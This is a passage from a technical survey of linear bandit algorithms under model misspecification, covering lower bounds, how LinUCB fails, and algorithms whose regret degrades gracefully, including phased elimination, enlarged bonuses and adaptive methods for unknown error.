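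Better features of the same kind could not extend the lower bound much further. Suppose some features fit every possible winner to within ε. Write the linear predictions in a k-by-k table, with one row for each possible winner. The entries on the diagonal are close to 1, all others are at most ε in absolute value, and the rank of the table is at most d. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* (2009), proved that the rank of such a table is at least of order

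log(k) / (ε² log(1/ε)),

provided that ε is below 1/4 and not smaller than about 1/√k. The coin-toss features thus use nearly as few dimensions as possible. With far fewer, some winners would no longer fit, and the learner could rule them out before making any query. Alon's theorem does not tell us how many queries this saves, so it leaves open how hard the intermediate cases are.

### Is the hard instance artificial?

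The lower bound comes from an example in which a recommendation system is built from coin tosses and a single article gets all the clicks. Real systems are not built this way, and hardly any catalogue has such an article, so it is unclear whether the bound matters outside such a case.

Du and colleagues argue that their examples are not pathological, because random feature vectors satisfy the lemma's conditions with probability at least 1/2. In this sense, almost every way of computing features leads to a hard problem. They add that a large d is common in practice, since the last layer of a modern neural network often has very many units.

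Van Roy and Dong draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same fact, that almost all random features are useless. They conclude that it is weak evidence about features that people have chosen for a reason. Features generated without looking at the rewards cannot contain any information about them, but an editor records an article's topic and age because these are related to what people read.

Van Roy and Dong seem right on this point. Real catalogues also differ from the example because they contain many articles with similar features. Two articles with identical features can differ by at most 2ε in expected reward, so an article whose expected reward exceeds all others by far more than 2ε cannot have the same features as any of them. In the hard instance, no article resembles any other, and a click on one gives almost no information about the rest.

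The example shows that a small ε alone is not evidence of useful features. With a million articles and 10,000 coin-toss features, for any single-winner pattern of clicks, some linear function of the features matches it to within 0.105. A site that knows only that its 10,000 features allow an error of 0.105 therefore can't tell whether they are any better than coin tosses. The same error with only 20 features would be much stronger evidence, because it takes thousands of random features to achieve it.

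*Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) gives related evidence for ordinary reward functions. It compares the number of samples a learner needs with and without features, for any task that only requires identifying good actions. Every set of expected rewards has a finite threshold, and if the learner's upper bound on the model error exceeds it, the lower bound on samples is the same with and without features. Features therefore cannot help if their error has no known limit, and this holds without any special arrangement of vectors. The threshold may be as large as the gap between the highest and lowest reward, though never larger, so the result does not establish a factor of √d for ordinary features.

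The lower bound applies to the worst features. Lattimore and colleagues point out that others are harmless. In the extreme case, all features are zero, and a small ε means that all actions are nearly equally good. Sparse features can still amplify the error, as *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) shows by constructing nearly orthogonal vectors with few nonzero entries. But for some smooth families of functions, Maran and Szepesvári prove that the amplification grows only logarithmically.

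## How standard optimistic exploration fails when the model is slightly wrong

The hard examples behind the ε√d limit require many actions and many features, but LinUCB can fail on a problem with only two features and four actions. On that problem, its loss per decision does not shrink as ε gets smaller. LinUCB fails there because its exploration bonus accounts for noise but not for model error.

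### A bonus that covers only noise

Suppose LinUCB has chosen t actions with feature vectors x_1, …, x_t. Let η_s be the noise in round s, and let Δ be the model error, as before. Substituting the rewards into the least-squares formula splits the error in the prediction for an action b into three parts:

φ(b)ᵀ(θ̂_t − θ) = φ(b)ᵀG_t⁻¹ Σ_s x_s η_s − φ(b)ᵀG_t⁻¹ θ + φ(b)ᵀG_t⁻¹ Σ_s x_s Δ(x_s).

The first part comes from noise, the second from the penalty on large weights and the third from model error. With high probability the first two together are at most

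β_t √( φ(b)ᵀ G_t⁻¹ φ(b) ),

which is the bonus. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the third can be as large as

ε√t · √( φ(b)ᵀ G_t⁻¹ φ(b) ).

Both contain the same square root, so we only need to compare β_t with ε√t. β_t grows like √(d log t), which is much slower than ε√t. For d = 2 and ε = 0.01, they are equal after about 700,000 rounds. From then on, the model error in a prediction can exceed the bonus. The confidence ellipsoid keeps shrinking, but its center may be far from θ.

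A learner usually corrects an overestimate by choosing the action and seeing a poor reward, but an underestimate may last because the learner gets no new data about an action it avoids. When the model is right, the bonus prevents this. But if model error pushes the optimistic value of the best action below that of another, LinUCB chooses the other one and may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

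### An example in two dimensions

Lattimore and colleagues give an example of this in a contextual bandit, where the available actions can change from round to round. The rewards have no noise, and θ = (1/2, −1/2). In the first n/2 rounds, the only available action is (ε, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ε) in even rounds. In the remaining n/2 rounds, the learner chooses between (2, 1) and (0, 0).

The linear function predicts ε/2 for the action (ε, 0), but its reward is −ε/2. It predicts −ε/2 for (0, ε), but the reward is ε/2. Both predictions are off by exactly ε. The linear function correctly predicts the other two rewards, so (2, 1) has reward 2 · 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2 and (0, 0) has reward 0.

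After the first half, LinUCB has seen each short action n/4 times. Both diagonal entries of G are 1 + nε²/4, and the estimate is

θ̂ = ( −c, c )  with  c = (nε²/8) / (1 + nε²/4).

As nε² grows, θ̂ tends to (−1/2, 1/2), the negative of the true weights. The rewards are off by only ε, but the feature vectors are also ε long, so least squares gets each weight wrong by 1. The prediction for (2, 1) is then about −1/2.

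The zero action has a prediction of 0 and a bonus of 0. LinUCB therefore chooses (2, 1) only while the bonus of that action exceeds about 1/2. With ε = 0.01 and the formula that Lattimore and colleagues use, β = 1 + √(2 log n + d log(1 + n/d)), the numbers at the start of the second half are:

| Rounds n | Prediction for (2, 1) | Bonus | Optimistic value | Choice | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
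| 10⁶ | −0.481 | 3.657 | 3.176 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 10⁷ | −0.498 | 1.262 | 0.764 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 10⁸ | −0.500 | 0.425 | −0.075 | (0, 0) | 25 million |
| 10⁹ | −0.500 | 0.142 | −0.358 | (0, 0) | 250 million |

With ten million rounds, LinUCB tries (2, 1), receives 1/2 and stays with it. With a hundred million, its confidence set has become so narrow around the wrong weights that it chooses (0, 0). A zero feature vector changes neither G nor θ̂, so LinUCB makes the same choice in all the remaining rounds. Adding noise of scale one would not help much. At n = 10⁸, the prediction would have a standard deviation of 0.045, and LinUCB would still choose (0, 0) forever with a probability of about 95%.

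LinUCB loses 1/2 in each of n/2 rounds, so its regret is n/4. (The appendix that contains the example gives −1 for the prediction and n/2 for the regret, but its own formula for θ̂ leads to −1/2 and n/4. The action (2, 1) is also longer than the analysis allows. Dividing its features by √5 scales its prediction, bonus and reward equally, so LinUCB makes the same choice.)

Dividing the regret by εn gives an amplification factor of 1/(4ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. It is 25 for ε = 0.01 and 2,500 for ε = 0.0001, while √d is 1.4. Large factors take a long time to appear. In this example, LinUCB fails from about 71 million rounds on when ε = 0.01, and from about a trillion when ε = 0.0001. A site with a million readers a day would reach 71 million rounds in about ten weeks.

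No other algorithm would have better data at the halfway point, because the menu offers no choice until then. But the data do not justify LinUCB's confidence. If each reward may be off by ε, the first weight can lie anywhere between −3/2 and 1/2, and the second anywhere between −1/2 and 3/2. The value of (2, 1) could then lie anywhere from −3.5 to 2.5. A learner that was optimistic over this whole range would try the action, and a single noiseless reward would reveal its value. The example therefore supports using a larger bonus, which is how Lattimore and colleagues repair LinUCB, rather than abandoning optimism. Their repair requires the learner to know ε. Vial, Parulekar and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes*, accordingly describe linear regret as a danger for LinUCB when ε is unknown.

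### One exceptional action among many

Linear regret under a wrong model was known before this example. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, studied fixed menus. They first proved that if an algorithm has expected regret of order d√n, up to logarithms, on every exactly linear problem with rewards of size at most 1, then there is a problem in which all rewards but one are exactly linear and the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to n.

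The proof uses the algorithm's efficiency against it:

1. Take a linear problem with one good action and c√n others, all worse by nearly the whole range of rewards.
2. Regret of at most αd√n means that the algorithm chooses the others about αd√n times in total. At least one of them therefore comes up no more than αd/c times on average, a number that does not grow with n.
3. Raise the reward of this neglected action until it is the best on the menu.
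4. The algorithm can notice the change only when it chooses that action. With a probability that does not depend on n, its few noisy observations look as they did before, and it stays with the old favourite in nearly all n rounds.

This is the same problem as searching for the single article that earns a reward, and it does not depend on optimism. The theorem also applies to the phased elimination algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues. This does not contradict their guarantee, which allows a loss of order ε√d per round and therefore linear regret, because the model error ε can be very large here. For example, if the neglected action has nearly the same features as some of its neighbours, ε is at least about half the amount by which its reward was raised.

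The theorem proves a trade-off between regret on the original problem and regret on the altered one. The standard UCB algorithm, an optimistic method that ignores the features, has regret of order √(kn) with k actions, or about n^(3/4) with √n actions, whether or not the rewards are linear. It therefore avoids linear regret on the altered problem but does worse than d√n on the original one when n is large. The construction also requires the number of actions to grow with the number of rounds. If k stays fixed while n increases, d√n wrong choices are eventually enough to test every action many times.

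A second theorem by Ghosh and colleagues is about OFUL itself. Suppose there are two actions with one feature each, of size 1 and 2, so a linear model with weight w predicts rewards of w and 2w. Suppose also that the second action is better and the first has a negative reward μ₁. Once OFUL has chosen the first action for long enough, its estimate of w is close to μ₁. It then predicts about 2μ₁ for the second action, which is lower than μ₁, so it keeps choosing the first.

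The proof assumes that OFUL has chosen the worse action almost all the time for an initial period. If the second action has a positive reward, OFUL would not normally do this, because it chooses that action as long as any positive weight is plausible. If both rewards are negative, however, OFUL can get stuck on the worse action even without this assumption. Suppose the first action's reward is −1 and the second's is −0.5. OFUL starts with the second action, receives −0.5, and estimates w at −0.25. Once it has ruled out positive weights, it switches to the first action. The rewards of −1 then push its estimate further down, and it never switches back.

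OFUL loses 0.5 per round here, but ε is also 0.5. Whenever OFUL is stuck in this way, it loses less than 3ε per round. Even someone who knew the best weight, −0.5, would predict −0.5 and −1 for the two actions and make the same choice. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) correctly states that standard linear bandit algorithms have linear regret under unrestricted misspecification, but this is little evidence of amplification, because the informed chooser who loses 2ε per decision also has linear regret. The example of Lattimore and colleagues is much stronger evidence against LinUCB because LinUCB's loss in it stays at 1/2 as ε goes to zero.

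### Testing for linearity first

Ghosh and colleagues propose checking the linear model before relying on it. Their algorithm, Robust Linear Bandit, first samples d actions m times each and fits a weight vector with a confidence ellipsoid. It uses the ellipsoid to compute an interval for the reward of one further action. It then samples that action m times and computes a second interval directly from the rewards. If the two intervals overlap, it runs OFUL for the remaining rounds; otherwise, it discards the features and runs UCB.

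The test can detect only widespread errors. Ghosh and colleagues call a deviation non-sparse if, for randomly chosen actions, predicting one action's reward from d others misses by at least some fixed amount l with probability at least 1 − β. (This β is unrelated to the one in LinUCB's bonus.) If one action in 1,000 is exceptional and d = 20, the 21 sampled actions include it only 2.1% of the time. By the first theorem, no efficient algorithm could be safe in that case.

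The regret is of order d√n for exactly linear rewards and √(kn) for large non-sparse deviations, up to logarithms in both cases. The second bound also contains a term proportional to βn, from the cases in which the actions picked for the test happen to fit the linear model. More samples per action do not reduce this term, so the regret is sublinear only if β is negligible. There is no guarantee for errors too small for the test to detect but too large for OFUL to tolerate.

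In simulations with 1,000 actions, 20 features and m = 50, the test takes 1,050 rounds. After that, the regret of Robust Linear Bandit followed OFUL's on linear rewards and UCB's on non-linear ones. Ghosh and colleagues put the probability of the test being wrong at 0.0001 in both cases, but 1,000 runs are too few to confirm this. The non-linear case was also easy to recognise, because every action deviated from the linear model by more than 2, even though the features and mean rewards were drawn from between 0 and 1.

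The second experiment used Yahoo! data from a contest on ranking search results, with ratings from 0 to 4. Ghosh and colleagues randomly selected 20,000 rows and 50 features and grouped the rows into 500 clusters. Each cluster became an action, with its average rating as the expected reward and its centre as the feature vector. A linear regression had an average error of 0.15 and a maximum error of 0.67, while the average reward was 1.13. With m = 70, the test correctly chose UCB after 3,570 rounds and avoided OFUL's high regret. With m = 10, it wrongly chose OFUL. Results were similar with 800 clusters, where m = 50 was enough for the test to choose correctly.

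The experiment confirms that OFUL can do badly on real data, but its model error is large. Least squares has the lowest root-mean-square error of any linear function, so ε must be between roughly 0.15 and 0.67. With 50 features, ε√d is then between 1.1 and 4.7, so a guarantee of that order is almost useless when the average reward is 1.13. The action set is also small enough that a learner could have tried all 500 actions seven times in the test's 3,570 rounds.

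### When a very small error does no harm

Gopalan, Maillard and Zaki (2016), in *Low-rank Bandits with Latent Mixtures*, found conditions under which unmodified OFUL keeps its usual regret on a fixed menu. They were studying a recommender system that has to estimate the features of its items from data, so that the features are always slightly wrong. The standard proof would have added a term proportional to n for this error. They showed that the term disappears if

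√( Σ_a Δ(a)² ) < min over a ≠ a* of ⟨θ, φ(a*) − φ(a)⟩ / ( 2κ ‖φ(a*) − φ(a)‖ ).

The left-hand side is the Euclidean norm of the vector of all model errors. On the right, the numerator is how much higher the linear function's value is at the best action a* than at another action a, and ‖φ(a*) − φ(a)‖ is the distance between their feature vectors. The number κ is the largest norm among the inverses of all invertible d-by-d matrices whose rows are feature vectors or coordinate vectors.

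Apart from noise and the penalty, OFUL's estimate equals θ plus a shift due to model error. This shift changes as the algorithm chooses some actions more often than others. Gopalan and colleagues prove that its length never exceeds κ times the left-hand side of the condition, however often each action is chosen. The condition then ensures that the shifted weights still rank a* first, with at least half of its original margin over every other action, so OFUL can identify the best action even if it never learns θ. The usual regret proof works with the shifted weights in place of θ. It gives regret of order d√n, multiplied by the largest ratio of an action's true suboptimality gap to its gap under the linear function, if that ratio is above 1.

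The condition becomes very strict when there are many actions. If every action is off by ε, the left-hand side is ε√k, as Lattimore and colleagues point out. The right-hand side is at most 1/2 when θ has length at most one, because κ is at least 1 and the margin is at most the distance between the feature vectors. With a million articles, ε must be below 0.0005 even in the best case. Two very similar articles lower this limit. If their feature vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), then κ is at least 14, and the limit falls to about 0.00004. It can fall further if another article is nearly as good as the best one.

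For short menus the result is more useful. Gopalan and colleagues simulated 20 users, 200 items and three types of taste. With estimated features, their algorithm had much lower regret than running UCB separately for each user, and its regret was fairly close to that of OFUL with the true features. In their theory, the estimated features may need a very large number of interactions to satisfy the condition, but the simulation showed no such delay. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) and *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) give other conditions, under which LinUCB succeeds despite some large errors.

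### Fixed menus and changing contexts

The example in which the amplification factor has no limit depends on the changing menu. If all four of its actions are on one fixed menu, again with ε = 0.01 and n = 10⁸, LinUCB first chooses (2, 1), because the longest feature vector has the largest bonus. It receives a reward of 1/2. The optimistic values of the two short actions stay below 0.1, so LinUCB never chooses anything else. In the contextual version, LinUCB has to spend the first half of the rounds collecting data that contain little information about (2, 1), and by the time that action appears, its bonus is too small for LinUCB to choose it.

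The evidence against unmodified LinUCB is weaker for fixed menus. Neither Gopalan and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues give an example of a fixed menu on which LinUCB loses far more than ε√d per decision, and neither group proves that no such menu exists.

Changing contexts alone do not make such a failure unavoidable. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) lists algorithms for changing menus and unknown ε whose regret from model error is of order ε√d per round, up to logarithms. However, a wide range of methods still incur some loss. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) observes informally that algorithms based on upper confidence bounds eventually choose almost greedily, because their bonuses vanish. It proves that policies of this kind, and most others that rely on a fitted model, can incur a loss of order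 √(kB) per round, where k is the number of actions and B is an average squared model error. This bound uses the average error instead of the maximum, so it is not directly comparable with ε√d.

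## Bandit algorithms whose regret degrades gracefully

An algorithm can avoid the failure of unmodified LinUCB by controlling which data it collects or by using a larger bonus. Lattimore and colleagues analysed one method of each kind. Both keep the usual regret when the model is exactly right and add a loss of order ε√d per round, up to logarithms, when it is not.

### Phased elimination on a fixed menu

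Phased elimination works in episodes, each about twice as long as the one before. It starts with all k actions in play and with m = ⌈4d log log d⌉ + 16, which is 627 for d = 100. Each episode has five steps:

1. Compute a near-optimal design ρ for the actions still in play, with worst-case leverage at most 2d.
2. Take each action a exactly ⌈mρ(a)⌉ times.
3. Fit θ̂ by least squares to the rewards from this episode only.
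4. Drop every action whose prediction is more than 2c below the highest prediction, where c = √((4d/m) log(1/α)).
5. Double m and begin the next episode.

The algorithm does not use ε, and its tolerance of 2c covers only noise, as LinUCB's bonus does. But its data are better because every episode follows a near-optimal design, which keeps all predictions within 2ε√d + c of the linear function θ with high probability.

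The regret bound follows from two consequences of this accuracy. First, actions that survive an episode are not much worse than the best action considered in it. A survivor's prediction is within 2c of the highest, and each prediction is off by at most 2ε√d + c, so the survivor's linear value is at most 4c + 4ε√d below the best. The gap in true rewards is at most 2ε larger.

Second, the algorithm may drop the best action, but it then keeps one that is nearly as good. Suppose the prediction for the best action is more than 2c below the highest prediction. Noise can explain 2c of this difference and amplified model error another 4ε√d. The action with the highest prediction, which always survives, therefore has a linear value at most 4ε√d lower than the best action's, and its true reward is lower by at most

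2ε(1 + 2√d).

This loss can recur at every elimination. In episode number j, the algorithm thus loses at most

2ε(j − 1)(1 + 2√d) + 4c + 4ε√d + 2ε

per round, where c comes from the previous episode. An episode has roughly m rounds, so its noise terms add up to order √(dm log(1/α)). Since m doubles each time, the last episode dominates this sum. The terms with ε add up to order εn√d log n, because there are about log n episodes. With α = 1/(kn), the rare failures of the confidence statements are negligible, and

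R_n ≤ C [ √(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n ]

for some constant C.

The last logarithm comes from the term with j − 1, which is the accumulated loss from repeatedly dropping the best remaining action. For d = 100 and ε = 0.0001, each such step adds at most 0.0042 to the loss per round. Ten episodes can finish within a million rounds, so the total could reach 0.042 per round. Lattimore and colleagues give no example in which this happens, and their lower bound has no such factor, so the logarithm may come from the proof alone. A learner that knows ε can avoid it by raising the tolerance in step 4 by about 4ε√d. The best action then stays in play with high probability, and the loss due to model error is of order εn√d.

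The algorithm is slow to start dropping actions. With d = 100, a million actions, a million rounds and noise of scale one, the tolerance is 8.4 in the first episode and doesn't fall below 1 until the eighth, which ends after about 160,000 rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm drops almost no actions before then. The tolerance is still 0.37 in the tenth episode, so a site with click rates of a few percent would need many more than a million readers to benefit.

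### An enlarged bonus for changing menus

Phased elimination doesn't suit contextual bandits. The actions its design requires may not be available in a given round, and the learner cannot permanently eliminate an action that does poorly in one context. In news recommendation, for example, an article that is poor for one reader may be the best for the next. An optimistic algorithm avoids both problems because it only compares the actions available in the current round. Lattimore and colleagues therefore kept LinUCB and enlarged its exploration bonus.

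The part of LinUCB's prediction that comes from model error, φ(a)ᵀG_t⁻¹ Σ_s x_s Δ(x_s), is at most ε Σ_s |φ(a)ᵀG_t⁻¹x_s|. The modified algorithm adds exactly this amount and chooses the action with the highest value of

⟨θ̂_t, φ(a)⟩ + β_t √( φ(a)ᵀ G_t⁻¹ φ(a) ) + ε Σ_s |φ(a)ᵀ G_t⁻¹ x_s|.

The second term covers noise and the penalty on large weights, and the third covers model error. So with high probability, every action's optimistic value is at least its linear value, as the usual proof requires.

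In the two-dimensional example where LinUCB fails, with ε = 0.01 and n = 10⁸, the new term for the action (2, 1) is 3.0. This raises the action's optimistic value from −0.075 to 2.92, so the algorithm tries it and receives a reward of 1/2. The algorithm then keeps choosing (2, 1), because the action's optimistic value cannot fall below its linear value of 1/2, while the zero action's optimistic value is 0. The regret drops from 25 million to zero.

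For the general bound, the loss in a round is at most twice the total bonus of the chosen action, plus 2ε. The noise bonuses add up to order d√n log n, as before. For the new term, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ_s |x_tᵀ G_{t−1}⁻¹ x_s| ≤ √t · √( Σ_s (x_tᵀ G_{t−1}⁻¹ x_s)² ) ≤ √t · √( x_tᵀ G_{t−1}⁻¹ x_t ).

The second inequality holds because the matrices x_s x_sᵀ add up to G_{t−1} minus the identity. Summing over rounds and applying Cauchy–Schwarz again, together with the elliptic potential lemma, gives at most n√(2d log(1 + n/d)). Hence

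R_n = O( d√n log n + εn√(d log n) ).

The loss due to model error is thus ε√(d log n) per round, which is within logarithmic factors of the limit for all algorithms.

The right-hand side of the Cauchy–Schwarz step can serve as a simpler bonus, ε√t · √(φ(a)ᵀG_t⁻¹φ(a)), which amounts to adding ε√t to β_t. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* uses a correction of this form. The simpler bonus gives worst-case regret of the same order and takes much less computation. The finer bonus requires a pass over all past rounds for every available action, because the absolute values prevent the learner from storing the sum in a d-by-d matrix.

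In return, the finer bonus can be smaller when the features don't amplify model error. The finer and cruder bonuses are nearly equal in the two-dimensional example, at 3.00 and 3.16. But if the features only record which of d groups an action belongs to, the sum of absolute values never exceeds 1, so the finer bonus adds at most ε. The cruder bonus adds about ε√d when all groups have equally many observations, and more for groups with few observations. With the finer bonus, the loss due to model error in this case is at most 4ε per round, with no factor of √d.

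Some analyses have a term of order εnd instead of εn√d. *Smooth Bandit Optimization* (Liu, Wang and Singh, 2020) uses the same finer bonus and proves a bound that contains 2εnd√(2 log(1 + n)). The paper attributes the extra √d to its assumption that a feature vector can have squared length up to d, whereas Lattimore and colleagues limit it to 1. The difference is largely due to how the features are scaled, since dividing all features by √d and multiplying the weights by √d changes neither the predictions nor ε. The larger term is therefore not evidence that model error is more harmful.

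Both versions of the bonus require the learner to know ε or an upper bound on it. This is realistic when the learner constructs the linear model itself. Liu and colleagues search for the maximum of a smooth function by dividing its domain into cells and fitting a polynomial in each. If they know how smooth the function is, the size of the cells determines ε. Takemori and Sato (2020), in *Approximation Theory Based Methods for RKHS Bandits*, approximate a smooth reward function by a combination of D simpler functions, with D large enough to make ε of order 1/√n, and then run phased elimination. The term εn√D is then of order √(Dn), no larger than the regret from noise. For very smooth functions, D grows only like a power of log n. A news site that takes its features from a pretrained neural network can't set ε this way.

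### When the learner does not know ε

A learner could guess ε, but guessing ten times too high makes the extra bonus ten times too large, and guessing too low may bring back the original failure. Starting low and doubling the guess when necessary is also difficult, because the learner seems unable to estimate ε without knowing the true rewards. Lattimore and colleagues left the contextual case with unknown ε open. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, solved it for any sequence of contexts and menus that does not depend on the learner's choices.

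Their algorithm chooses at random instead of optimistically. It starts from a regression method that predicts the rewards on the current menu and updates after each round. Let p̂(a) be the prediction for action a, and â the action with the highest prediction. For a menu of k actions, inverse-gap weighting chooses every other action with probability

1 / ( k + γ( p̂(â) − p̂(a) ) ),

and â with the remaining probability. The number γ controls how strongly the choice favors high predictions. With k = 4 and γ = 100, articles predicted to be 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 below the best have probabilities of 20%, 7% and 2%, and the best has 71%.

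These probabilities ensure that, whatever the true linear function is, the expected loss in a round is at most of order

k/γ + γ · (expected squared prediction error on the chosen action).

The learner observes the reward of the action it chooses, so ordinary regression theory limits exactly this error. Its total over n rounds is of order d log n + ε²n for a linear model. The total loss is therefore of order kn/γ + γ(d log n + ε²n), and the best γ gives

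√(kdn log n) + εn√k.

(The paper writes ε instead of ε² in this step, but its final algorithm uses the correct scaling.) As n grows, the best γ levels off at √k/ε. A learner given ε therefore keeps exploring at a fixed rate, while LinUCB's bonuses continue to shrink.

For long menus, Foster and colleagues use a different distribution, which replaces k with d. This distribution balances high predictions against a large log-determinant of the covariance matrix of the chosen features. If all predictions are equal, the learner maximises this determinant, much as an optimal design does. Otherwise, actions with higher predictions get more probability. The loss due to model error is then of order ε√d per round for menus of any length, but the best γ still depends on ε.

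To remove this dependence, Foster and colleagues run about log n copies of the algorithm, tuned for ε = e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on. A million rounds require 13 copies. A master algorithm, itself a bandit algorithm whose actions are the copies, decides in each round which copy makes the choice. The difficulty is that a copy which rarely gets a turn also learns slowly and may never show how good it is. Masters of this kind can compensate for this, but they usually need to know the regret of the best copy in advance, and here that would depend on ε. Foster and colleagues modify the copies so that rare turns increase only the part of the regret that comes from learning, and leave the part proportional to ε unchanged. The master therefore doesn't need ε either. For linear models the expected regret is

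O( d√n log n + ε̄n√d ).

Here ε̄ is the root mean square, over all rounds, of the largest error on each round's menu, using the single weight vector that makes the result smallest. If the model is off by 0.1 for one reader in a hundred and exact for everyone else, ε̄ is at most 0.01, while ε may be 0.1. Because the average is only over rounds, it does not reduce a large error on a single article that is on every menu.

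A further theorem by Foster and colleagues replaces √d in the error term with the square root of the menus' average dimension, which can be smaller than d. The learner does not need to know this average in advance. Suppose 80 features describe the reader and 20 describe the article, so d = 100. All articles on one reader's menu share the first 80 numbers, so the menu spans at most 20 dimensions, and the factor falls from 10 to about 4.5.

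Elimination is also possible with changing menus if the learner drops actions only for the current round. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) discusses one such method, published by Takemura and colleagues in 2021. It is a variant of SupLinUCB, with which Chu and colleagues obtained regret of order √(dn). SupLinUCB sorts past rounds into levels by how uncertain the chosen action was, fits a separate estimate at each level, and moves the current menu through the levels, dropping weak actions on the way. Takemura and colleagues' version has regret of order √(dn log k) + εn√d, up to logarithms, with high probability and without knowing ε. For short menus, the first term is smaller than that of Foster and colleagues, but the bound depends on the worst-case error, not the average.

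*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* avoids the master algorithm by making stronger assumptions. Contexts must come independently from a fixed distribution, and there are k actions. The learner only has to fit a model to a batch of past data. The method builds on FALCON+, which refits its model at the start of each epoch, doubles the length of the epochs, and chooses actions by inverse-gap weighting with a growing γ. FALCON+ can perform badly when the model is wrong. In one example, the learner chooses between two articles for each reader, who is described by a number x between 0 and 1. The first article gives a reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the second always gives 0.5. A linear model can separate the two groups of readers, and in some epochs FALCON+ finds one that does. It then shows the first article almost only to readers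 with x above 0.5, fits its next model to these skewed data, and makes many mistakes. The mistakes produce more balanced data, and the cycle repeats.

The modified algorithm, Safe-FALCON, also monitors the average reward. If the reward drops by more than a correct model would allow, the algorithm returns to an earlier policy that did well. Its extra loss is of order √k times an average error per round, and it does not require that error as an input. With 25 articles and 100 features, √k is 5 and √d is 10, so this can be the better guarantee. With a million articles, √k is 1,000 and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The two bounds also average the error differently. Foster and colleagues' bound uses the largest error on each menu, while Safe-FALCON's averages over the actions that a policy based on the model would choose.

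### Turning random menus into a fixed one

*Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) shows how a learner can still use phased elimination when each round's menu of actions is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Each weight vector w defines a policy that picks the available action with the highest value under w. If g(w) is the average feature vector of the actions this policy picks, and rewards are linear with weights θ, the policy earns ⟨θ, g(w)⟩ per round on average. Choosing a policy is therefore the same as choosing an action from a fixed menu of the vectors g(w).

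The learner has to estimate g from the menus it has seen, and errors in this estimate make the fixed problem slightly misspecified. Algorithms that tolerate model error are therefore useful even when the original rewards are exactly linear. If the original rewards have a model error of ε, the reduction gives regret of order d√(n log n) + εn√d log n. This bound holds with high probability, whereas the bound of Foster and colleagues is on the expected regret.

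*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* extends the method to menus that follow a Markov chain, as when a reader's interests change gradually. The learner's own choices must not affect the chain. Successive menus are now related, so the last round's reward contains information about the current menu, and the average g(w) no longer correctly describes what a policy will pick. The extension therefore withholds each reward from the bandit algorithm for a number of rounds proportional to log(n)/(1 − β), where β, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the influence of past menus fades. With β = 0.8 and a million rounds, the delay is about 70 rounds. This reduces the bias to at most a constant times 1/n. For a fixed β, the bound for misspecified rewards is the same as with independent menus. With exactly linear rewards and an unknown distribution of menus, the dependence between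 rounds multiplies the regret by about 1/√(1 − β), or 2.2 when β = 0.8.

An experiment with the method used recordings of a vehicle that drove around an outdoor site for about 20 minutes. The learner chose which group of microphones to activate, and the reward was higher the closer they were to the vehicle. This reward was not exactly linear in the features, which came from a small neural network. The new method had more regret than LinUCB at first and less later. It also overtook LinUCB when the experimenters replaced the rewards with exactly linear ones, so the advantage may have little to do with tolerance for model error. The experiment did not compare the method with the enlarged bonus.

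In a harder variant, an adversary can choose new weights every round. *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (van Erven, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) still assumes independent random menus and compares the learner with the best fixed policy. It also averages the menus into a fixed set of actions. After N menus, the approximation error is of order √(d log(Nk)/N). The learner can compute this bound, so it knows ε in this setting.

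The algorithms that achieve the best possible loss in this setting, ε√d per round, have running times that grow at least with the number of actions. In a shortest-path problem, where each route is an action and each road a feature, that number can be exponential in d. van Erven and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time as long as the learner can quickly find the best action for given weights, but it loses εd per round, a factor of √d more. Because the approximation error shrinks as the learner sees more menus, the final regret is still of order √n, but with a factor of d² instead of d^1.5. It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve d√n regret without a simulator that generates extra menus.

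### Finding every near-best action

A drug developer may want a list of all compounds that are nearly as good as the best one, because some will fail in later trials. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* studies this task, in which rewards during the search do not matter. The ε in the title is the developer's tolerance, not the model error. The algorithm, LinFACT, samples in phases according to an optimal design and classifies each action as soon as its confidence interval is narrow enough.

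Let s be the distance between the cut-off for a good action and the nearest expected reward on either side. When the model error ε is above zero, the theorem requires s to be greater than 2ε√d. The number of samples is then, apart from logarithms and a smaller term, of order

d / (s − 2ε√d)².

With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, s must be above 0.2. If s is 0.4, the bound is four times as large as for an exactly linear problem. A learner that knows ε can widen its confidence intervals by ε√d, and the paper states that the number of sampling rounds is then the same as without model error. This can only be true when s is large compared with ε√d, because the widened intervals never become narrower than ε√d.

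The algorithms of Foster and colleagues and of Takemura and colleagues do well without knowing ε. This is consistent with the paper's informal conclusion that features cannot help a learner with no upper bound on ε, because that conclusion concerns a different task. The learner there must produce a correct list with high probability, so it has to rule out the possibility that any untested compound is excellent. With no upper bound on ε, it can do so only by testing every compound.

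A regret guarantee requires no such proof. If an article that the site never showed is far better than the linear model predicts, ε is large, and so is the guarantee's bound on the loss. The site can therefore keep its loss in proportion to ε without knowing ε, but it cannot work out from the guarantee how large that loss is.

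## When the model is accurate where it matters for the decision

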